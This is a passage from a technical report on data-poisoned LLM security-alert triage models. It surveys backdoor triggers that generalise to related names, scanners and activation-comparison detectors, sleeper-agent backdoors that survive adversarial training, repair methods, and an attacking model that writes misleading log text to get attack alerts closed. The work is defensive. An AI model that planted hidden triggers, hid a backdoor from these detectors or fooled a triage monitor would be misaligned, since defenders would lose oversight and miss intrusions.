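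The paper describes the measure for refusal and the tone of an answer, but not for the safety classifier. To use it on a triage model, someone would have to find the internal signal for "malicious" and then check the method on models with known backdoors.

### A trigger that spread to other politicians

In some of the models, the trigger was a group of phrases that all referred to Joe Biden. The name "Joe Biden" never appeared in training, but it set off the behaviour in tests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned a rule about prominent American politicians from examples about one of them.

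A swap test may flag several people even if only one was the subject of the poisoned labels. If analysts mislabelled the attacks on one database administrator, the model might also dismiss attacks on other database administrators. The SOC then has to look for what the flagged accounts have in common, because a repair that covers only the first person identified would leave the rest of the group exposed.

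### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned examples

Another approach is to try to recover the lost training data from the model itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) prompted suspect models with only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and let them continue. Poisoned models often output examples from their fine-tuning data, and reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

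The scanner, developed at Microsoft, collects 510 such outputs and extracts recurring strings. It then scores each string by three signs of a trigger: attention from the rest of the prompt to the string is low, the model's next-word probabilities are unusually concentrated, and the answer differs from the normal one. It then tests whether any of the ten highest-scoring strings changes the model's behaviour.

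It detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply after a trigger and five of six that wrote insecure code after one. One of the strings it found for the second group looked nothing like the planted trigger but still made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

The method assumes a fixed trigger and a model that has memorised its poisoned examples. Both assumptions are doubtful for triage. Karlsen and Eilertsen computed the training loss only on the label, so training did little to make their models memorise the text of an alert. Certainty is also a weak sign of a backdoor in a classifier, because a classifier should be nearly certain about every easy alert. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the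 trigger produces a fixed reply, and recommends it as one part of a larger defence. Nobody appears to have tried the scanner on an alert classifier.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation when they ran the Microsoft scanner's extraction step on their own backdoored model. Their method doesn't require memorisation or knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but it does need a clean public model. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns how the suspect model normally works but not the backdoor, because the trigger doesn't occur in those prompts. The prompts on which the two models still differ most are the ones to investigate.

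One of their backdoors activated when someone expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter were six standard deviations above the average difference, and prompts about obsession with other fictional worlds were 2.7 standard deviations above it. An auditor can therefore get close to the trigger without guessing it. Across eight backdoored models, the method always ranked related prompts better than chance. But the team had placed a few groups of test prompts near the triggers by hand, and it expects the method to do poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related prompts.

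To apply this to triage, a SOC could train the imitation on ordinary harmless alerts and then compare the two models on attack alerts under each user's name. The SOC would have to keep real attack alerts under Alice's name out of the training data, because otherwise the imitation would also learn to dismiss them and the two models would no longer differ on them.

Finding a part of the model that responds to a name like "Alice" does not prove there is a backdoor, because any model that can read will have some internal response to the name. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into separate features, on models that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but had no control over the language of the answer. To show a backdoor, the auditor has to switch off the response to the name and see whether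 the verdict changes.

### Detectors that watch the output

Some detectors monitor a model's output as it is generated rather than examining its weights. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%, because a backdoored model tends to produce its planted text with unusually high confidence. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a similar run of high-confidence tokens, then changes the task and checks whether the run persists.

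Both report detection rates near 100% in most of their tests, which used planted sequences of many tokens. A triage model that outputs only a label writes one token, so the first detector can never raise an alarm and the second has almost nothing to measure. A model that explains its verdict writes more, but its reasons for dismissing Alice's attacks would probably differ from alert to alert.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

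In the best-known study of persistence, published in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents" and then tried to remove their backdoors. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

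Later work shows that persistence depends heavily on the kind of backdoor. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, planted several kinds in chat models and then trained the models further on 128 clean examples. Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, did a similar comparison with models that classify the emotion in a sentence. Both also tested a repair method of their own. The table shows how often the trigger still worked on Llama 2 7B:

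| Backdoor | Before | After further clean training | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude replies after a rare word (Kim and Lee) | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| Rude replies after a fixed sentence (Kim and Lee) | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| Rude replies to a certain writing style (Kim and Lee) | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Wrong emotion label, planted by poisoned data (*Lethe*) | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
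| Wrong emotion label, planted by editing weights (*Lethe*) | 100% | 8.7% | 5.2% |

Further training almost erased the writing-style trigger and the edited weights, but hardly affected the triggers made of words. The fourth row is the closest to triage because it concerns a classifier that learned wrong labels from poisoned data. Further training had no effect there, probably because none of the clean examples contained the trigger.

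Removing parts of the model is no more reliable. Hughes and colleagues deleted half the attention heads or half the feed-forward layers in their poisoned models. The refusal backdoor's success rate fell from about 21% to 10% or 7%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. When they deleted 90%, the backdoor that changed the tone of answers worked more often than before, in 61% to 81% of cases, and the models' general knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

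### Two recent repair methods

LETHE, presented at USENIX Security 2026, dilutes the backdoor by averaging the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model. The defender makes the clean model by fine-tuning the original base model with LoRA on about a tenth of the clean training data. The method also adds dictionary definitions of a few words to each prompt to draw attention away from the trigger. In classification tests on three main models, every backdoor's success rate fell below 7%.

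The method is less effective against an attacker who prepares for it, with an attack success rate of 13.5% to 15.3% according to the paper's table, although the text gives 8.6%. If the defender has no clean data, a language model can write some. With 1,600 synthetic examples, the trigger still worked 6.7% of the time and accuracy on normal sentences was 86.2%, compared with 3.1% and 92.9% for real data.

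Kim and Lee's MB-Defense requires control over the original training run, so it can't help a SOC that has only a finished model. The developer adds a few triggers of their own to the training data, each tied to a meaningless reply, and the model learns to treat these and the attacker's unknown trigger in partly the same way. The developer then trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, which also weakens the unknown one.

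The number of added triggers also has a large effect. In a test on Qwen3 1.7B, adding four triggers reduced the success rates of all four attacks to 0.5% or less. With six, the success rates ranged from 38.5% to 97.2%. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers teach the model to react to anything unusual. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger has no direct way to find the right number.

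### When repair is better than replacement

The safest remedy for a poisoned triage model is to retrain from a trusted base model on audited labels. The new model is never trained on the wrong labels, so nobody has to prove that a repair removed their effect. For a model trained on about 1,000 alerts, as in the Alice experiment, this means correcting or deleting 100 labels and repeating a short training run.

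LETHE's own results show that repairing a model may gain little over training the base model on clean data alone. On Llama 2 7B, the repaired emotion classifier reached 93.0% accuracy, and a classifier trained only on clean data reached 92.4%. Repair took 34 minutes, compared with 227 minutes for further training of the whole model. Training from the base model would probably take about as long as further training, so a repair would save roughly three hours, which matters little for a model that a SOC will use for months.

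Repair makes more sense if the SOC can't recreate the labels behind a good model. A supplier may have trained it on hundreds of thousands of alerts that the SOC will never see, while the SOC has only a few hundred of its own that it trusts. Those few hundred may be enough to weaken a backdoor but too few to train an equally good detector. The SOC should check this by training a replacement and comparing how many attacks each model misses. To repair the model, the SOC also needs permission to change the supplier's weights and a trusted copy of the base model.

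If a swap test has identified the affected source, the SOC can add correctly labelled attacks from that source to the repair data. It should then repeat the swap test with attacks that aren't in the repair data. After the repair, the false-dismissal rate for Alice should be about the same as for other users. The SOC should also check the rates for users like her.

A SOC that suspects a trigger but hasn't found it could still apply LETHE, which doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it couldn't test whether the backdoor still worked. Unless the model is very hard to replace, the SOC should discard it.

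## What a dismissed source costs a security team, and how to limit what the model may close

A SOC may run a biased model for months before a test exposes it. How much an intruder gains in that time depends largely on which alerts the model may close without human review. The SOC sets that limit and can change it without retraining the model.

### An intrusion through Alice's account

Suppose the triage model labels every alert about Alice benign, and an intruder gets her password. The intruder logs in from an unfamiliar address, runs a password-stealing tool on her laptop and copies files from a server. The sensors raise an alert each time, but the model closes them all before they reach the analysts' queue. If the model only advises, analysts do see the alerts, but marked "benign", perhaps with a sensible reason. The team's statistics may even improve, because a dashboard based on the model's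 verdicts counts each dismissed attack as a false positive that no analyst had to read.

A SIEM normally keeps closed alerts and the log events behind them until the retention period ends. If the SOC deletes logs after 90 days and the model's bias goes unnoticed for six months, the SOC can reconstruct only the last 90 days of the intrusion. It should also store the model version, prompt and answer with each closed alert, so that it can later find every alert a given version closed.

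An alert that doesn't name Alice can still expose the intruder. A network sensor may report the file server's address without naming a user, so the trigger is missing and the model should judge the alert normally. If the intruder also steals Berg's password and switches to his account, the alerts under Berg's name reach the analysts. An alert about the file server helps less if its events list Alice as the user who logged in, because the prompt then contains her name.

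Canale's simulation of a company with 200 employees and 35 log sources gives some idea of how much these other alerts help. Its best detection stage links users, devices and services that appear together in events, so that a suspicious event also raises the risk score of its neighbours. With a limit of ten false positives a day, the links raised detection from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in several layers of the company's systems, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks visible in one layer. The SOC therefore has few other chances to detect an intruder who never leaves Alice's laptop.

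Someone investigating Berg's alert also needs to be able to find Alice's. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, a Russian article on AI investigators, distinguishes closing an alert from ending an investigation and recommends keeping the links between alerts, the incident they belong to and the response. With these links, an analyst who learns that Berg's password was stolen can pull up the closed alerts from the laptop where the theft happened.

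### How closed alerts return as labels

The bias can grow if the SOC trains its next model on the current one's verdicts. Suppose the training data holds ten attacks from Alice's account, five of them mislabelled as benign. Over the next month the intruder causes 20 more alerts, the model closes them all, and the SOC adds its verdicts to the data. The mislabelled share of attacks from Alice's account has now risen from 50% to 83% (25 of 30), although nobody has tampered with the data again.

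The error can also spread to the detection rules. Canale's tuning method learns which rules fire on which users and machines during normal activity and suppresses those combinations, much as a SOC maintains a list of exceptions. If a SOC derived such exceptions from the model's verdicts, some rules would stop firing for Alice, and there would be no alert to reopen. Canale didn't test this, but the risk follows from how the tuning works.

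Leaving machine verdicts out of the training data breaks the feedback loop. Including only the verdicts an analyst has confirmed gives weaker protection, because analysts tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen.

### Analysts who see a "safe" verdict

Bono (2025) measured this effect for Microsoft in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without help. Another 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's phishing agent with a short justification, and knew that its "not malicious" verdicts were correct about 95% of the time. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by attaching a "not malicious" verdict and a plausible justification to malicious emails. Each analyst's queue contained one such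 email.

| | With the agent's verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email that the agent called safe: missed | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email that the agent called safe: judged harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless email that the agent called malicious: judged malicious | 54% | 48% |

The analysts relied on the agent much more when it called an email safe than when it raised an alarm. Some of that reliance was useful because it made them more accurate on harmless emails.

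The 46% and 17% correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. The difference is clear, but the agent's verdict may not explain all of it, because the groups also saw the emails in different orders. Analysts with the agent saw the emails it called malicious first, so the planted error always came after the fifth email. The control group saw the emails in random order. A third group worked through the sorted queue without seeing any verdicts. Its miss rate on these emails would have separated the effect of the verdict from the effect of the order, but Bono doesn't report it.

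Bono concludes that analysts add little by rereading emails the agent has cleared, and that a SOC should let the agent close them. That is reasonable if the agent's mistakes are rare and scattered, but not if the model may have a planted bias, because then the mistakes all concern one source and an attacker may know which. The same result also supports a different policy, in which people review some closed alerts without seeing the verdict first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. It also notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the task alone. A fluent reason for dismissing Alice's alert may therefore do more harm than a label with no explanation.

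Similar over-reliance appears outside security. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on 76 questions a model had answered wrongly, people who saw its output adopted the wrong answer more often than not. Practitioners know in general that these systems make mistakes. In the 2026 SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, covered in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 63% reported significant shortcomings in AI threat detection or response, and confident but wrong output was among the common failures. But Bono's analysts also knew the agent's error rate, and they still relied on it too much.

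Analysts do sometimes overrule an AI assistant. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes one in a working SOC, where analysts directly contradicted it on seven tickets. In all seven, the assistant had labeled the ticket malicious and the analyst closed it as benign, although only one was a clear error by the assistant. None of the seven cases shows an analyst catching an attack that the assistant had labeled benign.

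### How many attacks an ordinary model removes

A model can remove attacks from the queue even if no one has planted a bias in it. Canale counted these losses in attack cases, each of which is one intrusion with all its events. An intrusion can cause several alerts, and analysts miss it only if the model closes all of them.

In the first test, the simulation put 73 attack cases into a day and a half of scored activity, and the detection stage found 39. Each alert then went to one of two Google models, along with up to 25 log events and some background on the user or machine:

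| | Closed, of 59 alerts that showed an attack | Cases left with no alert, of 39 | False positives reaching analysts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 4 | 21 | 12 (31%) | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31 | 17 (44%) | 2.7 |

Letting Gemini 4 run its own searches reduced the losses to nine cases, but 9.3 false positives a day then got through. Without background information on the user's role, working hours and on-call status, Flash-Lite's pipeline caught 21% of all attacks instead of 30%, with no change in false positives.

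Ideally, an investigator would look harder before closing an alert than before escalating it. But the models in all five designs that Tsegai and colleagues first compared made roughly the same number of searches in both cases, and in four of the designs they retrieved fewer records before closing an alert.

### A policy that decides before the model

Canale then built a pipeline in which ordinary code decides which alerts the model may close at all. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its container, go straight to analysts. For everything else, the code keeps a risk score *r* between 0 and 1 for each user, device and service. When a new signal with weight *w* arrives, the score becomes

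1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

One signal with a weight of 0.7 raises the risk score from 0 to 0.7, and a second signal of the same weight raises it to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. A signal has less weight if its rule fires often, and the score halves every six hours. An alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more bypasses the model and goes to an analyst. The model processes the remaining alerts and can close one only if it outputs "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.

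Over three simulated two-day periods with 209 attack cases, the detection stage found 127. Of these, 102 reached analysts whatever the model said, and 25 depended on its verdict. Canale put several models in the final position, including Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on correctly labelled alerts from other simulated periods:

| Model in the final position | Alerts closed, of 482 it read | Attacks lost, of the 25 it decided | False positives reaching analysts per day |
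|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 170 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 4B, one training epoch | 354 | 15 | 2.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 173 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 4B, two training epochs | 74 | 0 | 10.2 |

Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open, so it lost no case. This protection would be weaker for a model biased against a name, because several alerts about one attack are likely to contain the same name.

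Canale poisoned none of these models, but the design limits what poisoning could do. The model cannot remove 102 of the 127 attacks, so a model biased against any source could have removed at most the other 25, or 20%. A model biased against one user would remove only those of the 25 that involve that user. The 20% limit does not hold for each user separately, though. If all the attacks involving Alice are among the 25, a model biased against her could remove every one of them.

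The limit also covers only attacks that the detection stage finds. That stage missed 82 of the 209 attacks. It found 113 of the 128 whose types Canale had used when tuning the rules, but only 14 of the 81 of other types. On three further simulated periods, generated after Canale had fixed the design, 23 of 128 detected attacks depended on the model, and Gemini 4 lost four of them, so its earlier record of no losses was partly luck. The limit on losses held again because it comes from the structure of the pipeline.

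The quality of the alerts that reach the model mattered even more than the closing rules. In one simulated period, the final pipeline with Gemini 4 kept 67% of all attacks, while the same model behind a simpler detection stage kept 37%. Both produced 3.3 false positives a day.

The simulated company of 200 people faces about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real SOC sees, so the proportions will differ elsewhere. But any SOC can use the same method to count how many of its own past attacks would have reached a person if the model had called everything benign.

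### Why the stated confidence gave no protection

The pipeline had two conditions for closing an alert, but one of them, a confidence threshold of 0.9, had no effect on the fine-tuned Qwen models. They always stated a confidence of 0.9, the figure in their training data, so every "benign" verdict met the threshold. Because the stated confidence never changed, no threshold could have separated good verdicts from bad ones. A threshold of 0.91 would have blocked every closure, including the correct ones.

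The risk limit worked because detection code computes the risk score from the signals before the model reads the alert, so wrong labels in the fine-tuning data can't lower it.

The two-epoch model avoided dismissing attacks by closing only about a fifth as many alerts as the one-epoch model, even though its training data left out ten of the 26 attack types. This doesn't show that longer training defends against poisoning, because all of the model's training labels were correct. If some alerts had been mislabelled, the second epoch would have repeated those too.

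Canale recommends calculating confidence outside the model's text, for instance from the probability of the verdict, and calibrating it on alerts the model hasn't trained on. This would fix the constant 0.9, but it probably wouldn't expose a planted bias. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) explains that calibration describes a model's accuracy across many similar inputs taken together. If a perfectly calibrated model closes 1,000 alerts at 97% confidence, 30 of those closures are wrong, and all ten of Alice's attacks could be among them. Calibration can also fail without an attacker, as CrowdStrike's did in its test week.

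A risk score can also miss real attacks. The Hacker News article draws on customer data from the security vendor Intezer, which scanned the memory of machines behind 82,000 alerts and found about 2,600 active infections. The endpoint sensor had already reported 51% of the infected machines as mitigated. A score that drops when the sensor reports success would have been too low for those machines. Nearly 1% of the real incidents in the data started as alerts of the lowest severity. Intezer has an interest in these numbers because it sells deeper investigation, but they are a good reason not to treat a low score as proof of safety. In Canale's design, the score also decays within hours, so slow attacks need a separate detector that tracks activity over a longer period.

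### Cover stories against the same pipeline

The policy also reduced the damage from misleading text in the logs. Canale let an attacking model write into log fields that an intruder controls, see the verdict and try again. The table leaves out cases that the triage model closed even without misleading text.

| Target | Cases attacked | Closed after one attempt | Closed after all attempts | The same, with both closing conditions |
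|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, up to eight attempts | 27 | 22% | 56% | 30% |
| Gemini 4, up to four attempts | 24 | 17% | 17% | 8% |

Against the complete pipeline with Gemini 4, the attacker removed none of the seven attacks it targeted. Twice it got the targeted alert closed, but another alert about the same attack remained. With only seven targets, a true success rate of about a third would still produce no successes 5% of the time.

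### What each limit costs in analyst time

Security teams can rarely have people read every alert. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 IT and security professionals for the vendor Prophet Security. An average investigation took about 75 minutes, and organisations left 28% of their alerts uninvestigated. Sixty percent of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. For many teams, the realistic alternative to a model's verdict is therefore no verdict, and every alert sent back to analysts takes time from another one.

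Suppose a model would close 900 alerts a day. At 75 minutes each, checking them all would take 1,125 hours. The measures below send back only some of them:

| Measure | Alerts sent back per day | Analyst hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limit that 3% of the closures exceed | 27 | 34 |
| Random review of 2% | 18 | 22.5 |
| Second model that flags 1.2% | 11 | 14 |
| No automatic closing for privileged accounts, which cause 5% of the closures | 45 | 56 |

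The shares for the risk limit and the privileged accounts are invented, but a SOC can count its own from a month of records. The hours are also uncertain, because respondents estimated 75 minutes for a full investigation, while Bono's analysts spent about a minute on each email. A ten-minute check would cut the 22.5 hours to three but miss more.

**Risk limits** are the best place to start because they don't depend on the model. In Canale's pipeline, the conditions on risk and confidence together kept four attacks over four and a half days that Gemini 4 would otherwise have removed. They also sent analysts 2.5 more false positives a day, which is about three hours of work at 75 minutes per alert. A limit helps Alice only if her attacks score high enough, so the SOC should test it on past incidents before relying on it.

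**Random review of closed alerts.** If the SOC reviews a share *s* of closed alerts and an intruder has caused *k* of them, the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

If a team reviews a random 2% of closed alerts, an intruder with 20 closed alerts has a 33% chance of appearing in the sample. For a 95% chance, the intruder would have to cause 149 alerts. Reviewers must also recognise the attack. If they miss 46% of attacks when they see a "safe" verdict, as in Bono's trial, the chance of catching the intruder falls from 33% to 20%. If they miss 17%, as the control group did, it falls only to 28%. These estimates are rough because the miss rates are for emails, but hiding the verdict takes almost no effort.

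The SOC can find more with the same 18 reviews if it uses most of them on serious alerts. Suppose each day's 90 most serious closures form their own group, and 4 of the intruder's 20 alerts fall into it. Reviewing a fifth of that group gives a 59% chance of drawing at least one of the 4. The detection rule, not the model, must decide which alerts are serious. The SOC should still choose a few closures to review entirely at random, or it will never learn what it misses in the rest. A swap test finds a bias against Alice with far less effort than these reviews, but only a review of real alerts shows whether someone has exploited it.

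**A second model of different origin** only has to read the alerts that the first model wants to close, and an analyst gets those on which the two disagree. It should have a different base model and different training labels, because copies of one model may share its bias. It also shouldn't see the first model's verdict. How much work it adds for analysts depends almost entirely on how many harmless alerts it flags. The three-role arrangement of Tsegai and colleagues escalated about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, which gives the 1.2% in the table. GPT-4o-mini flagged 18 of 50 harmless alerts in the evaluation by Jajodia and colleagues. At that rate, a second model would send 324 alerts a day back to analysts, far more than any of the other measures.

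But escalating more alerts isn't always wasteful. The three-role arrangement escalated more than any of the five earlier designs, and about 218 of its 230 escalations were real attacks.

**No automatic closing for privileged accounts.** An intruder with an administrator's account can do the most damage, so the SOC can require a person to decide on every alert about these accounts. The list of accounts should come from the company directory. The rule doesn't protect Alice's account if she is an ordinary employee, though it may catch the intruder when they move from her account to an administrator's. Administrators run unusual tools for good reasons and may set off many alerts, so this measure takes more analyst time than any other in the example. It also protects less than it appears to if the analyst reads the model's "benign" verdict before looking at the evidence.

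A SOC that can't adopt all four measures should probably start with the risk limit and the rule for privileged accounts, then add a small blind review. The second model is worth adding once a trial on past alerts shows that its false alarms are manageable.

Letting the model act on its verdicts saves the most time and needs the tightest limits. In Canale's simulation, people who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks in a median time of 28.7 minutes and did 76 reviews a day. When the model could isolate machines and close alerts on its own, the median time fell to 8.9 minutes and people did only six reviews a day, but only 17 attacks were contained. Two of the model's 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity.

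### After the SOC finds a bias

The first step is to stop the model from closing alerts, and doing so for all sources is safest because the test that exposed the bias against Alice may have missed other biases. If the SOC can't handle the volume, it can go back to an earlier model that passed its swap tests, or let the current one keep closing low-risk alerts from accounts unlike Alice's. In the meantime, analysts shouldn't see the biased model's verdicts on her alerts. The SOC should also save the model's weights, the prompts and the training data before anyone corrects them, and pause deleting old logs.

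Next, the team reopens the closed alerts. The search should go back at least to the day the model went into use, and further if the wrong labels came from analysts who were already closing the same alerts by habit. It should include alerts about other machines and services if the events in those alerts mention Alice. If there are 400 alerts, full investigations would take 500 hours, so the team needs to start with the most serious. The first 30 would take 37.5 hours, about a week for one analyst. If one of them proves to be a real attack, the SOC has to lock the intruder out of Alice's account and search the logs for the same tools and addresses elsewhere, as well as dealing with the faulty model.

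At the same time, the team can start tracing who or what labelled Alice's attacks benign, and when. It also has to find every other model trained on the same data. If the SOC downloaded the model and has no labels to trace, it can warn the publisher and the hub, and test any other models it has from that publisher.

Finally, the SOC trains a replacement from a trusted base model, which is usually safer than repairing the old one. Before training, it corrects the wrong labels and removes all of the biased model's verdicts from the training data, including those about other users. The attacks the team found among Alice's reopened alerts are now among its most useful examples. Some should go into the training data with the right label, and the rest into the next swap test. If the new model dismisses Alice's attacks no more often than anyone else's, the SOC can allow automatic closing again,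 at first with a higher rate of blind review for her account and similar ones.
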